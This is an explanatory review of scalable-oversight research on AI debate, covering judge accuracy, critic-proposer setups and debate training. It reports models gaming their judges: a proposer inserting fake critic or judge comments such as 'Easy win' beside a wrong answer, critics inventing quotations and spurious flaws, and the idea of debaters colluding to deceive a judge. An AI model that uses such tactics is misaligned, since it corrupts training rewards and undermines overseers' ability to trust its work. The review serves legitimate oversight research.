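In 2018, AI systems were still worse than people at most tasks, so Irving and his co-authors had little choice but to make the debaters in the *AI safety via debate* experiment better informed than the judge, rather than better at reasoning.

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players saw a digit and each told the judge which one it was, but only one of them was honest. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge until four or six were visible. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest player could pick misleading ones. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The players weren't trained. Instead, a search program chose each of their moves by trying out 10,000 continuations.

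| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy with random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Honest wins when the liar can change its digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Honest wins when the liar must commit to a digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The last row overstates how much debate helped. With random pixels, the judge chooses among ten digits, but when both players have committed, it chooses between two and would be right half the time by guessing. The middle row is a fairer comparison, because all ten digits remain possible and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. In that row, debate adds 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six.

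Most of the successful lies claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest player couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. Ought's film-review experiment later had the same weakness.

This game tests whether an honest player can select good evidence, but not whether a judge can follow an argument, because a pixel needs no explanation and can't be false.

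### Stories the judge can't read

By 2024, language models could argue in ordinary English. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and others had models debate questions about stories from QuALITY, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each debater argued for one of two answers and supported it with short quotations that software checked against the story.

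Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% when they answered without help. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Letting the judge ask questions between rounds did not improve accuracy further. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which is encouraging for training debaters by rewarding them for winning.

But a judge who hasn't read the story knows almost nothing about it, so nearly any relevant quotation helps. Some of the 28-point gain probably comes from showing the judge relevant passages rather than from helping the judge assess an argument. The experiments by Parrish and colleagues support this, since arguments didn't help judges who could search the story themselves.

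Khan and his colleagues also tried a few tasks without a hidden text. Debate did no better on these than letting the judge answer directly, but the judge was the same model as the debaters, so there was no capability gap either.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

A team at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of disadvantage in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The team used 128 questions from each of nine sets and made about five million calls to language models. In three sets, the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, the judge and debaters saw the same material. Five of those six covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the sixth combined text with images.

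Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote three rounds of arguments for opposing answers, and one of four judge models then chose an answer. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone. The last column covers the five text-only sets.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
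| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The two middle rows matter most for scalable oversight, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the debates and the last judge was as capable as the debaters. For the judges in those middle rows, debate gave a small advantage or none once they could see everything the debaters saw. Debate also made no clear difference on the questions with images, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could act as judge.

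Even on tasks that normally hid an article from the judges, they did best when they could read it themselves. Debate passed on the article's information imperfectly, and even a weak model could have used that information directly.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But the team acknowledges that consultancy was an easy baseline, because its adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

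In their 2018 paper, Irving and his co-authors partly anticipated that the advantage might shrink. They knew that hidden information was only a substitute for greater ability, but they didn't say which results might fail to carry over. Gemma's results were also partly anticipated, since they fit Irving and Askell's intuition that debate helps only judges above some level of ability.

### Why more argument didn't help

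The Google DeepMind team cut the debates from three rounds to one and found no significant change in accuracy. This is surprising because, in the 2018 theorem, each extra round lets the judge settle harder problems. The published worries included judges who keep changing their minds, but not later rounds that make no difference, so this difficulty counts as one discovered through experiment.

This result doesn't contradict the theorem. In the debate about counting primes, every round narrows the dispute. The models wrote free-form arguments with no rule requiring them to narrow it, so a third round could repeat the first. The Google DeepMind team suggested trying cross-examination. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues study the limits of free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

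Choosing the most persuasive of four draft arguments didn't noticeably improve accuracy either. The team used this as an easy substitute for training debaters to win, but real training may have quite different effects. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes judge hacking as the default outcome unless the rules restrict the players.

The judges may also have lacked practice. Developers mostly train and test models on answering questions, so judging a debate is a less familiar task. In a separate experiment, GPT-3.5 judged debates between stronger GPT-4o models. Before GPT-3.5 was trained to judge, it was no more accurate with any of the debaters than without them. After training, its accuracy rose with the debaters' skill.

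The models' honesty training probably made the debates too easy, because it may have weakened the side arguing for the wrong answer.

### Letting the stronger model choose its answer

Assigning answers at random is convenient for an experiment, but a real system would normally give its own best answer. The Google DeepMind team therefore also looked at the cases where a debater or adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself.

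With a single adviser, judges mostly accepted whatever it said, so they were very accurate when it was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. Adding an opponent made judges more sceptical, so they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. Overall, judges did better with the adviser alone when an article was hidden, and about equally well with either method when nothing was hidden.

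Recchia and colleagues found a similar trade-off with people. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the verdicts are used. If developers use them to train the stronger model, a wrong answer that the judge accepts teaches that model to repeat the mistake.

One reader concluded from the study that it is "extraordinarily difficult" to get a judge to do better than trusting the stronger model, and that trusting it fails exactly when people most need the judge. The team thought this conclusion was probably too strong.

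### What happens as the gap grows

A judge that can supervise a slightly stronger model may not be able to supervise a much stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight changes with the gap in strength. They used Elo ratings, which predict results in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven.

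Engels and colleagues rated each model on how well it judged debates and on how well it misled judges as a debater. They compared both ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but about equally good at misleading judges. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, neither rating changed much with general ability.

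If more capable models become better judges without becoming better at misleading judges, supervision should get easier as models improve. But a more capable judge can also answer more questions correctly without help, so a rising rating doesn't show how much the debates contributed.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often a chain of supervision would succeed at every step. In such a chain, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next, up to the model of interest. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time with the best number of steps. Two steps that each succeeded 72% of the time would give about the same result. The estimate is lower for stronger systems.

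The number depends on extending fitted lines to whole chains that nobody has run. Engels and colleagues also assume the debaters oppose each other, and note that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

### When a critic helps

In the experiments so far, both debaters usually had to defend an assigned answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a proposer and a critic instead. The proposer writes a solution to a problem, and the critic says whether it agrees and why. After two more rounds of argument, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge and both debaters see the same material, and neither debater has to defend a claim it doesn't believe.

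The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. A June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics and gives these scores:

| Problems | Debaters and judge | Solution alone | Solution and proposer's defence | Solution and critic's first statement | Full debate |
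|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
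| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The score, called macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and wrong ones. If 61% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts every solution is 61% accurate but scores only 0.38.

Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, but clearly improved on showing the judge the solution alone in only four, by 5 to 19 points. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate looked better than consultancy there because the proposer's defence in consultancy had persuaded the judge to accept wrong solutions.

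On the programming tasks and puzzles where debate helped, it mostly helped judges catch mistakes. Judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often after a debate than after a consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. Nearly all of this benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rounds in 94–99% of cases, much as the Google DeepMind team had found.

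A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours a judge that accepts and rejects equally often, which could make debate look better even if the judge was guessing. Elasky and colleagues calculated that for the larger Qwen models on programming, this would account for about one point of the 14-point difference between debate and consultancy. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 points. However, a simpler prompt for the judge halved the 14-point difference, so the size of debate's advantage is uncertain.

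The other objection was that the experiment isn't really debate. The critic may agree with the proposer, so the setup resembles a grader with an assistant and doesn't test what happens when a capable model tries to mislead. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their design is not adversarial and plan to test both adversarial and non-adversarial designs. Their current design does avoid a problem that Jiang, Chen and colleagues (*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, 2026) see in ordinary debate, where models have a reason to be persuasive whether or not this serves the truth.

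### Critics that know no more than the judge

In the original five pairings, the models were better at checking solutions than at solving problems. Those that solved 60–74% of the problems themselves correctly assessed 76–91% of solutions. People often hope this gap will make oversight work, but it didn't predict where debate would help, because the judge is also better at checking than at solving.

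Debate helped the judge when the critic was clearly better at checking than the judge was. On the programming tasks, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better, and neither judge gained from the debate. In the three pairings with a clear gain, the critic had a meaningful lead over the judge.

The theorem in "AI safety via debate" (2018) assumes that the opponent can always find the lie, and the paper discusses the risk that debaters will be too weak to refute one. A critic that can't recognise a wrong solution has the same limitation.

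The judge also has to examine what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' explanations and reported how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 78–100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, because it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

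Irving and his co-authors expected judges who couldn't tell whether an alleged flaw was real, but they didn't anticipate a judge that can check the flaw yet stops trying once someone else has given an opinion.

The two conditions were either both met or both unmet in all five pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. The stronger models also tended to meet both, so the effect of the conditions is hard to separate from that of general ability.

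These high rates of checking cover only correct verdicts, so they may understate how much even the successful judges relied on the critic. Those judges' scores were within three points of the critic's own. The larger Qwen judge, one of the successful ones, correctly classified about 88% of solutions when the critic was right but only 47% when it was wrong. The wrong critiques probably came on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from judges rubber-stamping a better-informed critic.

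### Knowing that an answer is wrong and showing why

A critic helps a judge only if it knows something the judge doesn't and can state it in a form the judge can use. Suppose 40 of 100 programs contain a bug. The judge alone would find 20 of them, and the critic can recognise 32. If the critic names an input that makes each of those 32 programs fail, the judge can run each program on its input and reject all 32. If the critic can only say that a program looks wrong, the judge has to either ignore it and catch 20, or trust it and accept its false alarms too, in which case the judge adds nothing to the critic's verdict.

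Tests that hide a text from the judge meet both conditions almost automatically. The debaters have read the story, and genuine quotations let them pass on some of what they know. When the gap is in capability instead, a model may know that a proof is wrong without being able to point to the faulty step, or may point to it in terms the judge can't follow.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well models could write answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and write critiques explaining what was wrong. The critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise. Even large models seemed able to detect flaws that they could not or did not describe in their critiques.

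The gap they measured limits what debate can achieve. If a model can detect a flaw but can't explain it, a debate won't give the judge everything the model knows. The 2018 paper warned that some sound reasoning may use concepts that a judge can't be brought to understand, but that warning did not cover a debater that can't explain its own judgement.

### When a few checks make the judge worse

Letting a judge check some facts might help when it can't tell whether to trust a debater. One researcher tried this with 106 questions about three invented continents. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a page-long description of the relevant continent and argued for opposing answers. The judge read the debate and could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a claim. That copy could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

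| Checks allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five checks than with none. The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 checks, but that result comes from only 39 debates, while each of the other figures comes from 318.

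About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes happened because a check cast doubt on an honest claim. In one case, the judge asked whether the description stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute. The checking model answered "no" instead of "not addressed", which made the honest debater seem to be lying.

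In about 80% of its new mistakes, the smaller judge instead checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater on the question itself.

Better instructions for the model doing the checking might prevent many of the larger judge's mistakes. The smaller judge's mistakes are harder to fix, because checks help only if the judge can first identify which facts matter. The questions may also have been unusually easy, since the larger judge was right 98% of the time without checks.

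The digit game had already shown that a liar can mislead a judge using only true evidence, so this difficulty was partly foreseen. Here, though, the judge was misled by facts it had chosen itself, whereas in the digit game the players chose what the judge saw.

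## Training models to debate

Irving and his co-authors proposed debate as a training method in 2018, but for years most researchers tested it with models that had not been trained to debate. Those tests can show whether a debate helps a judge, but not what a model learns from training on thousands of verdicts.

### The first attempts

In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, the models had failed to engage with their opponents and to stay coherent over several rounds, so each debater wrote a single argument for an assigned answer without seeing the other side's. The winning argument received a reward that grew with the judge's confidence, and the losing argument received an equal penalty.

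Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Anthropic also trained the judge on the right answers to other questions, which raised its accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge with the same training but no arguments to read stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned to make better use of arguments.

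The 2018 paper partly anticipated that models might be unable to keep up a debate. It discussed debaters too weak to refute a lie, but not debaters that ignore each other. Guan and Hou later found again, in much smaller models, that the debaters couldn't keep up a debate.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) raised judge accuracy by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶) by training the debaters. They used the same kind of questions and a small model, Llama 3 8B. At each turn, they generated two speeches for the same side and trained the model to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side. By the end, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. Models trained as consultants also became more persuasive, but their judges became no more accurate.

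The debaters seem to have improved by offering more evidence. The final version quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as the first. The consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98% of what the final version of the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first speech. Rebuttals hardly mattered, since the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's.

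The judge also needed training before it could provide useful rewards. GPT-4 Turbo at first agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time, and its probabilities were overconfident. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on the verdicts of human judges from earlier experiments. This difficulty was only partly foreseen. Published work had raised the general worry about poor judges by 2019, but not the possibility that a judge would tend to agree with whoever is speaking.

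Both projects assigned each debater an answer, so they could measure judge accuracy but not proposer accuracy. A developer who trains a model by debate cares more about proposer accuracy, because users will see the model's answers without a debate. Three studies from 2026 measured proposer accuracy.

### One training step

All three used a proposer and a critic. Researchers had also tried letting two debaters each offer a solution, with the judge picking the better one. Elasky and colleagues gave this up early because the debaters had no incentive to engage with each other when the judge looked only at the quality of their final answers. Another team, which trained open models, found that the debaters often gave essentially the same solution and then argued over superficial details.

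The judge also has to reward one of the solutions when both are wrong. How to choose between wrong answers in a way that improves the model is "a little bit underexplored", according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The 2018 and 2019 lists of worries don't mention debaters who have nothing to disagree about, so this difficulty counts as one found in practice.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, a training step goes as follows:

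1. The model receives a mathematics problem and, as the proposer, writes a solution that ends in a final answer. It can reason at length first, but neither the critic nor the judge sees that reasoning.
2. The same model, now as the critic, reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads all of this and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does so eight times, independently.
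4. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six votes accept the solution, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that, in each role, it becomes more likely to write the kind of response that earned a high reward. The judge never changes.

To compare how well responses do, the system generates several from the same point in the debate, such as several critiques of one solution. Roughly half of each batch trains the proposer, and the rest trains the critic.

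These steps don't use the true answer. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could check the answers afterwards to see how training had gone. They are more interested in tasks where no program can check the answer, such as writing code that passes its tests and is also maintainable.

The rewards also don't depend on whether a critique is true. If the proposer's solution is correct, a critic that says so may lose all eight votes and earn nothing, but a critic that invents a flaw and wins two votes earns 0.25.

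### Fooling a judge that hears one side

Debate training is usually compared with training the proposer with the judge alone. Without a critic, the judge can be easy to fool. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small models on school-level word problems, mostly with larger models as judges. In one pairing, the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100% over 150 training steps, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 9%. Even the most accurate judge in the study accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

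When Kenton and colleagues trained a much stronger model this way, it learned to add comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic who wasn't there. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training.

In one problem, a boss places nine numbered letters on a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters could be typed. The model assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, which gives 128 orders. The correct number is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9 or may receive it later in the afternoon. The model then wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", referring to the critic, and called the problem an "Easy win". The judge accepted the answer.

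The judge's own explanations became shorter as training went on, falling from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became more superficial.

### Selecting responses instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested a cheaper substitute called best-of-N sampling. The model writes N solutions to a question, the judge scores them, and the experimenters keep the highest-scoring one. This selects for whatever the judge scores highly, as training would, but leaves the model unchanged. Experimenters can strengthen the critic in the same way, by keeping the critique that lowers the judge's score the most.

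The 28 questions were programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs that software can check. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost about $500 per question. In the main tests, the judge was a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B.

When the judge's score alone decided which solution to keep, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the puzzles but fell on the programming problems, where the judge increasingly preferred wrong solutions. Adding a critic removed this effect. But choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one did not detectably change the proposer's accuracy on any of the three kinds of question.

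Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped further on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. Debate also beat letting the proposer think at greater length, up to the length of a whole debate, on programming and puzzles. The extra thinking worked better on the proofs.

A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, mostly because it could work out an input on which the program failed. One problem asked how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N branches of length M. The proposed program used a formula that fitted the example in the question. In one critique, the critic tried the formula on several small trees and found no mismatch, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. In another, the critic considered a tree with two branches of length one, where the formula gives 6, and objected that the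 right value was 4. The judge's confidence fell to zero. The right value is 5, so the critic had found a real error despite miscalculating the answer.

On another problem, even the strongest critique contained no working counterexample, and selecting for damage lowered accuracy.

The lack of any overall gain from better critics is weak evidence that critics don't need training. Stricter selection makes the estimates noisier, so small gains are hard to detect. The debaters also wrote without any private reasoning. In a follow-up analysis, one of the researchers found that extra critiques helped, mainly because averaging the judge's score over many of them made the score more reliable. Picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems where the proposer replied.

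Best-of-N sampling also treats every question separately, so the model can't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next, as it could in real training. Kenton and colleagues found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that a judge may make the same mistakes on many kinds of problems, whereas mathematical methods are more specific.

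### Better solutions and a worse judge

The team working with open models trained both players on competition mathematics. In the short game, a proposer gave a solution and a critic critiqued it. The long game added a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters played both roles, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged.

Proposer accuracy rose in every run. In both games, the proposer did better than one trained with the judge alone and worse than one trained on the true answers, as the team had expected. When the Qwen model was also the judge, all the methods did about equally well, because Qwen could classify nearly every solution correctly from the start.

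Meanwhile, after about 50 steps of the long game, the judge, Llama, became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, for example as "not sufficient as a proof". In the long game, it also learned to agree in its first critique that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its final statement, which the proposer couldn't answer.

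Solutions can improve even as the judge becomes less accurate, because the proposer learns from differences in reward. In an invented example, the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After critiques become harsher, it accepts only 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the solutions are right, judge accuracy falls from 75% to 62.5%. But a right solution still receives an average reward of 0.30, compared with 0.05 for a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions. The team's algorithm ran eight debates on each problem and subtracted the average reward for each role, which removes the effect of uniform harshness by the judge.

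This can't continue indefinitely. If the critic won every debate, every solution would earn zero, and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

The team blames two of its rules. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, whether or not the solution is right, and the critic always speaks last. Possible fixes include a large penalty for critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time. The team had not reported testing either. Its results so far come from a single run of each method, and it had put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic.

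Judge hacking and spurious critiques were both foreseen, the latter because the 2018 paper expected judges who can't tell whether an alleged flaw is real. The last-minute reversal was partly foreseen. The same paper suggested that speaking order might be an advantage, but it did not describe a debater that hides its objection until the opponent can no longer reply. The fact that proposer accuracy can rise while judge accuracy falls seems to have been discovered in practice rather than predicted. It means that judge accuracy, the usual measure in earlier experiments, can be a poor guide to what training will do.

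### A steadier judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

| Source of the rewards | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
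| True answers | 77.30% |

The last row gives a rough upper limit on what the model could learn from these problems. The gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers is 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 points. Adding a critic gained 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 points, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap (2.11 ÷ 4.67).

That percentage is sensitive to small changes. It would be 56% if debate's result were half a point higher. The figure for true answers comes from a single run, the figure for the judge alone from three, and the figure for debate from four runs with different word limits or instructions. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

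They also used the true answers to find when accuracy peaked in each run. Developers without those answers wouldn't know when to stop, so what happens after the peak matters more. With the judge alone, accuracy declined while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held steady for much longer.

The critic often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped. In one problem, the proposer gave a minimum value that no permitted numbers can produce. The critic explained this within a 100-word limit, and the judge rejected the answer. At other times the critic complained about the wording of a problem, for example over whether the numbers had to be real, but these complaints rarely won a majority of the votes.

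Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. One version of its instructions told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. This made no lasting difference, because only votes against the solution earned a reward.

Rewards also overrode instructions to be dishonest. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to hide a mistake in each solution and give a wrong final answer. The proposer's accuracy started very low but rose with training to about the usual peak, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

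### An extra round for a weaker judge

In the tests without training, later rounds of debate had usually made no difference. Kenton and colleagues suspected this was because their judge could solve many of the problems itself, so they switched off its reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words.

A proposer trained without a critic quickly learned to fool this weakened judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. With both the critic and the reply, training against the weakened judge produced a proposer almost as good as the one trained with the normal judge and a critic alone. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding the reply had not helped.

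The critic mostly bluffed in debates before the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. When the proposer could reply, it used the same style and added accusations against the critic. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics after reading both sides. The extra round seems to have helped, although neither player used it in the way the designers of debate had hoped.

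### Keeping the game balanced

In the first runs of debate training at Google DeepMind, the judge was biased towards long arguments. The critic's statements grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Human judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiment had shown a small bias of the same kind, but nobody was training the debaters in that experiment to exploit it.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques and replies to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted a penalty that grew with every extra word. All three limits kept the game stable. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate, but proposer accuracy held up.

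The 150-word limit is a problem because some real errors take longer than that to explain to a weak judge. Barnes and colleagues had the same trouble with human debaters, who couldn't reliably expose an ambiguity in 250 characters. Kenton and colleagues regard the word limit as a temporary solution and want rules or judges that would allow longer critiques.

Researchers had foreseen the kind of judge hacking the critic did with length, but had only partly foreseen the need to balance the two roles. In 2018, Irving and his co-authors worried that one debater might be stronger than the other, but here one model played both roles and the critic still had the easier task. Hubinger came closer by warning that attacking and defending might not be equally easy, though he did not explain how the difference would affect training.

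Training two players at once also required a learning rate four times lower than training the proposer alone. The learning rate sets how much the model changes at each step. When both players change quickly, each adapts to a version of its opponent that has since changed. The 2018 paper had warned that training might cycle in this way without making progress.

To check for such cycles, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers from each stage of a run against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. The proposer seemed to improve until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no clear sign of cycling. The drawback was slower training, because the steps were smaller and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions.

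A third adjustment was to train the critic throughout. In preliminary runs, using a fixed critic worked no better than using none, and sometimes worse. The same was true of games in which the judge could declare a draw. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that an ordinary, unimproved critic was enough.

The two results may be compatible. The proposer in Arcadia Alignment's experiment only chose among solutions that the model had already written, whereas a proposer in training can discover what a fixed critic overlooks and exploit it on every problem. The 2018 warning about unequal debaters already covered this danger.

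*RLAC* (2025) proposes a different way to discourage a critic from inventing flaws. The critic names one test that it expects the solution to fail, and an external validator, such as a program, runs it. The critic earns a reward only if the solution fails. *RLAC* reports that critics trained under this rule alongside the model worked better than fixed ones. The method suits code and factual claims, but it needs a validator that can settle the dispute, and debate is meant for tasks where only the judge can do that.

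### Techniques that failed

Kenton and colleagues also tried to protect the judge without using a critic. In one attempt, they showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. They hoped a wrong solution would be less convincing next to a correct one. But the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than before, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Published work had already raised the general worry about biased judges, but not the possibility that a comparison would make the problem worse, so this result counts as half foreseen.

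In another attempt, the proposer had to write its solution as short, numbered steps. This resembles Ought's idea of making each step small enough to judge easily. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that keeping to the format took up capacity the model would otherwise have used for the mathematics. This failure was also partly foreseen, since the 2018 paper had raised a similar worry about the effort of playing the debate game.

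They then looked at why the critic stopped improving so early. They kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. When rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. It improved slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

The critic could therefore learn to recognise a wrong solution but had trouble convincing the judge that it was wrong. Saunders and colleagues had seen a related gap in 2022, when models detected flaws that they did not describe. Here, however, the problem may lie with the judge. Its votes may vary too much between readings to give a clear signal, or it may not change its verdict once it has worked through a solution. The 2018 paper warned about judges who hold on to false beliefs, which would cover the second cause. Earlier work covered the first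 only through a general worry about poor judges. Until someone finds the cause, it is safer to call the problem partly foreseen.

This result also limits what better training can achieve. A critic earns the same reward for exposing a real error as for inventing one that the judge believes. If real errors are hard to explain to the judge and invented ones are easy, more training will lead the critic to invent more errors.

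### Why the two training studies disagree

The open-model team found that debate training made the judge worse, while Kenton and colleagues found that it kept the judge steady. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. In the open-model study, the Qwen model could already solve most of the competition problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this led the open-model team to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens so that it had room to improve. Their own proposer still had a lot to learn about the mathematics and could reason at length.

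This may be part of the explanation, because when most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find and can earn more only by attacking correct work. But that doesn't explain why Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of takeover on their harder problems before they limited the length of critiques. The open-model team had no comparable limit, since 768 tokens allow several hundred words. The word limit therefore has more direct evidence behind it than the other differences between the studies.

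Letting the critic speak last probably matters less than the open-model team suggests. The critic also spoke last in the main version of Kenton and colleagues' game, and the judge's verdicts held steady.

The judges also differed. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could solve two-thirds of the problems itself and checked solutions step by step. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic began to bluff much as the Qwen critic had. A stronger judge in the open-model experiments came to reject correct solutions more gradually and less often than Llama did.

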